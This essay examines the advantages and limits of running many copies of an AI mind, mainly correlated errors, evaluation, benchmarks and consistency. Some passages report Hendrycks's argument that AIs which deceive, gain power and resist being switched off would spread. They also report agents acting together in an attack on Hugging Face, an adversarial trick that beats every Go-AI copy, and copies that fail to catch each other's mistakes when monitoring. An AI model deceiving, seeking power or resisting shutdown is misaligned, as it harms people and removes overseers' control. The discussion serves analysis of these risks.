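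The insurer could keep every instance's base weights fixed and train only an adapter, a small set of added weights, for each one. An adapter trained on one instance would then work on any other, though adding several together could still cause the interference that affects merged models. If the instances changed all their weights instead, an adapter trained on one might not work on another.

Pooling notes avoids the problem of matching weights, but somebody has to choose which notes to keep. If 200 instances each write ten lessons a day, the shared playbook grows by 2,000 a day. Some will contradict each other, and the skill-file tests suggest that an agent gains little from a very long document. A bad lesson also spreads as easily as a good one, much as an agent can inherit goal drift from another agent's record.

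Learning on the job also makes testing harder. When all the instances have the same frozen weights, the insurer can test one before release and know what the others are running. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes how testing before release stops being reliable when a model keeps updating while it serves customers. The computer scientist Yejin Choi similarly warned at Davos that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid. With 200 separate learners, the insurer would have to repeat the tests on each one.

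A company running 200 instances of a model could keep them identical by pooling their experience, training a single model on it and copying the new weights to every instance. An instance that worked out how a garage pads its invoices would have to rely on its notes until the next update. Updating every night would shorten the wait but leave only a few hours to check what the model had learned before all 200 instances acted on it.

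## What many identical copies gain and lose

Two hundred identical claims agents can settle about 200 times as many claims as one, provided the claims don't depend on each other. Each copy handles its own file and needs no information about the others.

Hardware limits the number of copies, because each needs its own share of chips, memory and electricity. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that this limit can rise quickly, since copies that earn more than they cost can pay for more hardware. If the hardware for one copy costs $50,000, and the copy earns $100,000 a year after paying for its electricity, it can pay for a second in six months. If every copy does the same, one becomes about 1,000 in five years. Growth would slow as the copies used up the best-paid work, and Shulman and Bostrom think wages could fall until a copy earns little more than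 it costs to run.

### Splitting one job

Copies help much less when they all work on one job. A rule named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl gives the most they can save:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/N]

Here N is the number of copies and f is the share of the work that they can divide. Suppose a fraud inquiry takes one machine 100 hours. Copies can divide the 90 hours spent reading old files and checking invoices, so f is 0.9. The other ten hours of work must be done in order, because what one witness says determines whom to phone next.

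| Copies | Hours to finish | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.09 | 9.9 |

The last 900 copies together save 49 minutes. Even that is an overestimate, because the formula leaves out the time copies spend briefing each other and undoing each other's work, as happened early in the Bun translation.

In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom says many important algorithms are hard to run in parallel. He considers this a disadvantage for the brain, whose slow neurons force it to do many things at once. It is also a disadvantage for a group of copies that each think no faster than a person.

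An insurer with a thousand copies would usually give each one its own inquiry, so its output over the year would rise nearly a thousandfold. Amdahl's law limits how much the copies can speed up a single inquiry, so it matters most in an emergency or a race.

### Keeping the best attempt

Copies can also attempt the same thing in different ways. In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky imagines uploads that copy themselves hundreds of times to solve a problem or learn a skill, then keep the most successful version and make many copies of it. If an approach has a 1 percent chance of working, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

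The gain can be large for skills too. Suppose 100 copies each spend six weeks learning to assess batteries, and their final abilities follow a bell curve. On average, the best copy will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. An employer can then fill a whole department with duplicates of that copy, which she can't do with the best of 100 human trainees.

As with voting, this works only if the copies differ, so the operators must give them different methods or different practice.

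The gain also depends on how well the insurer can identify the best performer. If it chooses by a test that correlates only 0.5 with performance on real claims, the expected gain falls from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.25, because the top score is partly luck.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much a group's score can depend on being able to tell which member is right. On 98.4 percent of its questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, so someone who could always identify that model would have had an almost perfect score. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. These were different models, so some were more likely to be correct where others were wrong than copies of one model would be.

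### The copy clan

Human organisations waste effort because their members want different things. A claims handler may approve a friend's claim, hide a mistake from her manager or compete with a colleague for promotion. Bostrom defines a "copy clan" as a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal. Such a group would have none of these conflicts. But Bostrom assumes the common goal, so we can't infer from his definition whether copying a mind also copies its goal.

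Identical copies don't always work toward the same goal. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, learned by playing against itself. Both sides in these games run on the same weights, but each plays to beat the other because one is playing black and the other white.

Language models can end up on opposite sides in the same way. An insurer could rent a model to keep payments down while a garage rents the same model to push them up. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects users to give AI agents many different goals, with stricter or looser rules on how to pursue them.

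Instances with the same instructions can begin to behave differently as their contexts fill up. Some models drift from their goals when they take over the record of an agent that is already drifting, so two instances working for one employer could pursue different goals because they inherited different records.

A future mind might hold its goals more firmly in its weights. It would then matter whether those goals were about the world or about the mind itself. Copies of a mind that wants every claim settled fairly all want the same thing. But if the mind wants to keep running, each copy wants its own instance to keep running, so two copies that need the same chip are rivals. An upload of a selfish person would have this problem from the start.

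On Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers why an upload's copy would co-operate in an experiment. It might agree with the purpose, expect a comfortable retirement in return, or regard the other copies as itself. An upload could also judge beforehand how likely its copy is to co-operate by examining its own state of mind, since the copy would start with the same one. This is an advantage over hiring a stranger, but it should weaken with time. Karnofsky expects copies with different experiences to form different opinions, and recommends making copies partly for that reason.

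### A thousand copies of one opinion

A customer who thinks her payment is too low may ask for a second opinion. If that opinion comes from another copy of the same artificial mind, it will tend to repeat any mistake the first copy made.

The error in any judgement has a part that all the judges share and a part that is each judge's own. Let σ be the standard deviation of a judge's errors over many claims, and ρ the correlation between two judges' errors. The shared part then has a variance of ρσ², and each judge's own part has a variance of (1 − ρ)σ². When N judges average their answers, their own errors partly cancel, but the shared error stays as it was:

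variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

For judges who are typically $20 off, and whose errors average zero over all claims, this gives:

| Correlation between judges (ρ) | Error of 10 judges' average | Error of 1,000 judges' average | Independent judges that would do as well as the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.3 | $0.6 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | $10.6 | $9.0 | 5 |
| 0.6 | $16.0 | $15.5 | 1.7 |
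| 0.9 | $19.1 | $19.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | $20 | $20 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.6, the thousand judges provide less information than two independent ones, and adding a million more would barely change that. Perfectly consistent copies are in the bottom row, where a second opinion adds no information.

Consistency doesn't make those copies worse, however. Suppose a model's estimates are typically off by $20, with a correlation of 0.6 between the errors of its runs, and its developers remove all the random variation without changing its average answers. A single run is then typically off by $15.50, which is as good as averaging a thousand of the old runs. But copies can't give the insurer the much smaller error it would get by averaging the estimates of a thousand judges with different blind spots.

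Voting has a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives it for judges whose hidden scores are correlated, where each judge errs when their score falls below a threshold. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time and the correlation is 0.6, adding more judges can raise the vote's accuracy to only about 75 percent. If the judges were independent, 25 votes would be enough to reach 98 percent.

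### How much language models agree when they are wrong

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) made the closest measurement of ρ for copies in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 models to estimate 529 quantities that nobody would know exactly, and measured each error as a power of ten. The errors in two answers from the same model were correlated at about 0.91. Thirty answers from one model were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7 percent. If the answers had scattered around the truth on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by at least 74 percent.

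When copies read each other's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers within a team shrank by 93 percent over three rounds, but the error they shared hardly changed. Someone watching the discussion might have mistaken the growing agreement for progress.

Different models were more useful than copies, and the correlation between the different models' errors was about 0.59. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6 percent less error than teams of copies of one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. All 15 models were open, with at most 72 billion weights, and the researchers turned off any thinking mode, so the figures may not hold for the strongest systems.

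Larger models don't seem to be more independent of each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. On the Colombian law questions, models that failed picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

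Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. By the same formula, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. On the main set of sentences, the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single model 71.8 percent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

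People did better in Kohli's tests, with corresponding figures of 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, but this comparison favours them because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people. A mistake that most people make was therefore counted as the right answer.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three models forecast 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. But some of the 0.77 comes from the way error is measured rather than from shared misconceptions. Error here is the stated probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), so two forecasters who answer 50 percent to every question have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made any particular mistake.

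The overlap in models' errors also varies with the task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 practical calculations and found that the correlation between two models' successes and failures ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. An insurer that wants a real second opinion should therefore ask a different model, and preferably a person as well, and measure how often they fail together on its own claims.

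### One trick that beats every copy

A mistake shared by every copy is more dangerous when someone is looking for it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, with less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs.

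The attacker's main trick was to let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. More search helped only a little, since the attacker still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Human experts learned the trick and used it without a computer's help, and it also worked on several other superhuman Go programs.

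An opponent could exploit such a weakness in a strong human player to beat that one person, but a thousand copies of KataGo would all lose the same way. Even if the copies voted on each move, they would still choose the losing one.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice on examples of the attack.** KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. The improved version never lost to the original attacker, but after some further training the attacker won up to 92 percent of its games.
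- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, a new attacker won 81 percent of games with less than 5 percent of the defender's training computation. It won only 4 percent when the defender searched eight times as many positions per move, although another attacker still won 42 percent with far more search than that.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers built a new Go program around a transformer, the design that language models use. A modified attacker beat it in 78 percent of games.

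So the defences made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. Most of the new attacks still relied on rings of stones, and KataGo's developer, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, described two of the later ones as the same basic attack.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against an identical opponent may never encounter the strategies that both misjudge. If this is right, an insurer training a claims agent to detect fraud shouldn't rely on copies of that agent to invent the fraudulent claims it practises on.

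Copying does help with repairs. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, and an insurer could copy the repaired weights to every instance. But the fraudster can also search one copy for the next weakness and then exploit it in all of them.

### From many copies to catastrophe

Hendrycks argues that advantages like these could let AIs displace people. He expects companies and armies that hand work to AIs to outcompete those that don't, and he thinks the AIs that spread most will tend to be the ones that deceive, gain power and resist being switched off. He also expects AIs to form better groups than people do, since an AI might maintain thousands or millions of meaningful relationships, compared with perhaps 100 to 200 for a person.

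Hendrycks's argument doesn't fit easily with the copy clan, because natural selection needs variation and perfect copies don't vary. He gets the variation from different developers, users and goals, which would also stop AIs from forming one clan. Both could be true if several clans competed, each internally united. But someone who expects AIs to be both fiercely competitive and perfectly united has to say which of them are competing and which are united.

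*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, warns against judging capability by the number of copies. Each copy needs computing power and energy, and often local information, tools and permission to act. Copies may also co-ordinate badly and share vulnerabilities. Hendrycks could still be right, since AIs could acquire much of what they need if people kept delegating work to them. But a forecast of a million copies is incomplete unless it explains where their computing power and energy would come from and what they could access.

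With the necessary hardware and access, a million AI workers of ordinary human ability that shared a harmful goal could be enormously effective at achieving it. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents had acted together in a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Shared weaknesses could make a hostile group of copies easier to stop. Defenders who found one input that confused a copy might be able to use it against all of them, much as an amateur who learned the ring trick could beat any number of Go programs. But the defenders would have to find such an input in time, and the copies might be able to repair themselves.

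The same weaknesses are a danger to people who rely on copies. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been independent and random. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, but any whom the models misjudged had nowhere else to apply.

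Using copies to supervise each other is risky for the same reason. Kim and colleagues also had models mark other models' answers, and found that the markers gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. The marker often had the same wrong answer as the model it was marking, so it counted that answer as right. Two copies of one model would share even more errors. If an insurer had one copy settle claims and another approve them, the second could catch random slips, but it would probably approve the mistakes that every copy makes.

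## How far evidence from present systems carries over

Most of the evidence about machines comes from language models released between 2024 and 2026, and the first human-level artificial mind may work quite differently. People who use these models to predict how future minds will behave tend to make one of three inferences.

When people infer that a weakness, strength or trend in present systems will last, they are assuming that its cause will last too. Agents lose their way in year-long jobs today, and they will always do so only if later machines share the cause of this weakness. Anyone with the weights can copy a language model in minutes, but every artificial mind will be as easy to copy only if future designs keep the property that makes copying easy. A steady trend in test results will continue only if whatever has driven it keeps going and the test can register further progress.

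### Two meanings of "human-level"

Suppose researchers score a machine on ten abilities, including focus, consistency and passing on skills, and measure each score in standard deviations from the human average. If the machine scores 2 on each of those three and averages zero across all ten, its other seven scores must average about −0.86, so it would be worse than about 80 percent of people at a typical one of those seven. If it instead matches the human average on the other seven, it averages 0.6 across all ten, which puts it above human level overall.

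The claim that a machine no cleverer than a person would outperform one assumes the machine matches people on the other seven. Genewein and colleagues think the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks, because current models already are. A machine of exactly equal skill is therefore not a realistic forecast, though imagining one is useful for working out where an advantage comes from.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call a model jagged if its strengths and weaknesses are distributed differently from people's. As an example, they scored two Google models on competition mathematics and visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in the puzzles, so its overall average of 0.49 doesn't reflect its performance on either task. Gemini 3 Pro was above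 the human average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, so the visual weakness had disappeared within one generation. The example covers only two tasks, and the mathematics scores compare the models with experts.

Morris and colleagues suggest judging how close a system is to AGI by the level it reaches in every ability, and treating its strongest abilities separately. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists attention among the ten faculties that a general intelligence needs. If "human-level" requires the human median on all ten, a machine that is more distractible than most people isn't human-level, however good it is at mathematics. Part of the claim about focus is then true by definition, but whether a human-level machine would be *more* focused than people is still an open question.

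The answer also depends on which people the machine has to match. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard, while Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Most such adults have never settled an insurance claim, so a machine could easily outperform them at this and still be worse than the insurer's staff. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, since people differ in education and in the tools they have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the party making the claim usually chooses the tasks too. These objections are a good reason to name the tasks and the people in any comparison, but a comparison with particular claims handlers can still be meaningful.

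### Limits that models have overtaken

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38 percent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98.

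The first and last scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI released a corrected problem set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems. But faulty problems can't explain much of the rise. If 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 percent on the full set would mean solving about 9 percent of the valid problems.

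OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 percent of the problems OpenAI hadn't seen and 25 percent of those it had, though the difference could be due to chance. Leaked answers therefore probably don't explain that model's score, but this isn't evidence either way about Astra.

Anyone who had concluded in July 2025 that language models couldn't solve such problems would have been wrong within 14 months. That should make people cautious about calling any present weakness permanent, including poor focus on long jobs. But other weaknesses may not disappear as quickly. *The Shape of AI*, a post on Ethan Mollick's blog One Useful Thing, describes research in which models improved rapidly at reading, mathematics and reasoning but hardly at all at memory.

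Some causes of weakness in present systems may last longer than others. The policy researcher Helen Toner points out in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, but business strategy has no such check. Some jobs also depend on information that is hard to put into a model's context, such as which colleague can approve an exception, and in others an opponent is trying to mislead the model. An insurance fraud inquiry has all three difficulties. Toner argues that AI may overcome them much later than other weaknesses, not that it never will.

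It also matters whether a failure is an isolated fault or a symptom of a missing ability. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a model that kept proposing invalid chess positions, although it could have checked them by writing a program with software it had already loaded. The paper attributes this to poor metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. It says a later model might get this example right. But if that model's metacognition were still poor, the same kind of failure would appear elsewhere, for instance in a claims agent that kept phoning a garage that never answered.

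### Whether steadiness has kept up

Models have probably become steadier more slowly than they have become better at solving problems, but the evidence is uneven. In the Princeton tests, Rabanser and colleagues found only slight gains in overall reliability over 24 months. The newest models they tested date from May 2026, so the results don't cover Astra. In MerchantBench, agents did far worse than novices at running a shop for a year, but the benchmark has no earlier results for comparison. The time horizons METR measures have grown quickly, but a longer horizon can reflect better problem-solving as well as steadier work.

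A sufficiently capable machine would be consistent on any task that it had nearly mastered. If a model solved 42 of 43 problems in each of two runs, for example, the results could differ on at most two problems. But employers will give better machines harder jobs, and on those jobs consistency may still be poor. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs and eight altogether, so it solved only four both times. The runs used different software, which may account for some of the difference.

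Results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an agent can work out what to do in unfamiliar environments, suggest that performance over many steps can also improve suddenly. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was 0.5 percent or less at its release in March 2026. In September, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the context. The foundation's Greg Kamradt, quoted by OpenAI, said that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. Each level is much shorter than the year in a shop that MerchantBench covers, but on both tests the result depended heavily on the harness.

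Progress on consistency may also have been slow because developers focused on other qualities. Rabanser and colleagues found that models had become noticeably better at matching their stated confidence to their success rate and at obeying restrictions, but their consistency had improved little. They suggest developers deliberately trained for the qualities that improved. If so, consistency might improve quickly once developers make it a priority.

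### What keeps a trend going

A steady trend may depend on several causes, and some of them can stop. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar multiplies by about 1.5 each year, spending on AI hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 each year. If spending stopped growing and the rest continued, it would multiply by only 4.5. After five years, developers would have about a hundredth of the effective computing power they would have had if all three had kept growing.

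More computing power would also have to make agents more consistent, not just more capable. The Princeton results give some reason to doubt that it would, since smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. The evidence from FrontierMath is limited too, because a score of 97.6 percent can hardly rise further. The benchmark can no longer show whether models are improving at mathematics, let alone at anything else.

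Toner quotes Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, who distrusts following a trend to its end point and assuming that what happens on the way doesn't matter much. The years in between matter a great deal to an employer. If machines learn to solve hard claims in 2027 but can't reliably finish long ones until 2032, the insurer will spend five years with machines that need people to keep them on track.

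### What comes with being software

Present models have strengths that future minds might lack. A language model, an emulated brain and a machine that never stops learning would all be software, but they would have different advantages.

| Design | Focus | Consistency | Skill transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with fixed weights | No bodily fatigue, but training and harness determine how well it stays on task | Repeats answers exactly if operators remove the randomness, but may treat reworded claims differently | Operators can copy the whole model, or move one skill between models with the same base weights |
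| Emulated brain | Tires and gets bored like the original person, unless operators restart or edit it | Repeats answers exactly from one saved state, but otherwise varies like a person | Operators can copy the whole mind, but not move one skill between uploads of different people |
| Machine that never stops learning | No bodily fatigue, but can learn bad habits | Changes its answers as it learns | Operators can copy the whole mind, but this replaces what the receiver had learned |

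In all three designs, operators can save the mind's whole state, restore it and run as many copies as they have hardware for. This follows because the mind is software on standard digital computers, and it would not follow if the mind ran on hardware that nobody can copy. The other advantages depend on the builders' choices and skill.

Copying an emulated brain also gives less consistency than it seems to. The insurer could reload the same upload before every claim and give it the same random numbers, and the upload would then make the same decision whenever it read the same file. But it could still decide differently if the same dent were described in other words.

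These advantages can also conflict, because fixed weights keep a model's copies identical but stop it from learning on the job. Burnell and colleagues think robust AI systems should be able to learn and retain new skills over time. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and proposes judging machines mainly by how quickly and efficiently they learn skills. A machine built to do well by that standard might pay one customer $900 for a dent in March and another $1,100 for the same dent in September, because it had learned something in between. The second decision may be better, but it is inconsistent with the first.

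If a human-level mind has to keep learning, it may not be as uniform as today's models. Its owners could freeze it for months at a time, giving up some of its ability to learn in exchange for consistency, an option that employers of people don't have.

### Is inconsistency the price of intelligence?

If general intelligence inevitably made a mind erratic or distractible, better engineering couldn't remove those faults. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued in a 2023 blog post that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* calls some of his arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusion, and mentions that he surveyed his friends.

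Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect incoherence. First, a language model moves through an enormous number of possible states as it works. Almost none of the systems that could do this would move steadily towards one goal, and a more capable model has even more states in which it could stray from it. Second, random deviations build up over a long task unless something corrects them.

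The argument about possible systems proves too much. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that practically none of those systems would write grammatical English either, but training reliably produces models that do. Laboratories now put great effort into training agents to finish long tasks. The post also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. In a reply, a member of the research team agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and that "coherence" was a confusing name for the narrower property of how consistent errors are across repeated samples.

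Other critics doubt that the experiments measure a single thing. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measured incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and remedy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results could also be explained by something unrelated to the models. If either is right, the findings are poor evidence for a general law about intelligence.

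The argument that departures accumulate is stronger, but it applies to any long process without checks. The agents that translated Bun made plenty of mistakes, and the compiler and tests caught many of them. A mind capable enough to check its work may therefore keep departures from accumulating.

Thinking Machines removed the variation between exact repeats of a prompt without changing the model's weights, so a model need not vary in this way to be equally capable. A model that needs some randomness to do its best work could explore several possibilities before settling on one decision. Sensitivity to wording is harder to remove, but Rabanser and colleagues found the latest models modestly less sensitive to it. One would expect the opposite if greater intelligence brought greater sensitivity.

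Distractibility is more plausibly useful. Burnell and colleagues describe attention as a balance between ignoring distractions and noticing unexpected changes. A claims handler who concentrates so hard on a damaged battery that she misses a message withdrawing the claim is too focused. Boredom may similarly help people judge when to move on. Any mind with limited attention has to make this compromise, but an insurer could make it less of a problem by having a second instance of the artificial mind watch for messages and interrupt the first only when one mattered.

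Some human distraction doesn't help with the task either. A handler thinking about dinner is no more likely to notice the withdrawn claim. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities shaped by constraints and selective pressures, and argues that the most capable machines need not share the human pattern. On that view, how often people's minds wander tells us little about machines. Machines may still be distractible, since irrelevant text already misleads some models in ways that would hardly trouble a person.

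A mind in a changing world probably has to be open to some interruption, but the arguments don't show that it has to decide the same claim differently on different days.

### A fair test

Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and machines the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The tasks should be private, so that no model has seen them in training, and an independent group should check the results. They report that good tests of attention and learning are scarce. To test the equal-skill claim, researchers would need to extend this plan to cover long jobs, repeated cases and how skills are passed on.

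Researchers would first have to match the machines with trained claims handlers of equal skill. Matching average scores isn't enough, because a machine that is excellent at dent claims and very bad at battery claims can have the same average as a handler who is fair at both. The researchers should match scores on short claims of each type, then confirm the match on new claims, since some scores will have matched by luck.

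Everyone would then work on long claims for the same number of hours, with the same access to files and software. Some emails would be irrelevant, and a few would report changes that ought to stop the work. Researchers should score responses to both kinds, because a worker could avoid every distraction by reading no emails. They should also vary the order of easy and hard steps, so that a rise in errors late in the job isn't simply due to the hard steps coming last. In a separate round, the machine could work day and night to show how much of its advantage comes from longer hours.

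To measure consistency, the researchers would repeat some claims weeks later, partly reworded. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) stresses that solving a task once doesn't show that an agent can do it reliably, so the researchers should repeat long claims as well as short ones.

To test skill transfer, the researchers could invent a new kind of vehicle, so that neither experience nor training data would help. One handler and one machine would learn through practice to assess claims for it. The handler could then teach other people, while the machine's operators could copy its weights or share its notes with other machines. The researchers would measure how long it took the receivers to do as well as the sender on new claims, and should add the time the first learner needed. All the people and machines should also retake their old tests, because a machine may have lost other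 skills.

Three people, as in MerchantBench, would be too few. If handlers' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of three handlers has a standard error of about 8.7 points, so a ten-point difference between people and machines could easily be due to chance. With 100 handlers, the standard error is 1.5 points. A thousand runs of one model would provide evidence only about that model, so the test would have to include several models, preferably of different designs.

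Researchers could also change one part of a machine at a time. If a new harness removed most of the errors the machine makes late in a job, they would have no reason to expect the same weakness in a machine with better software. If the errors persisted across harnesses, models and designs, they would have much stronger evidence that the weakness would last.
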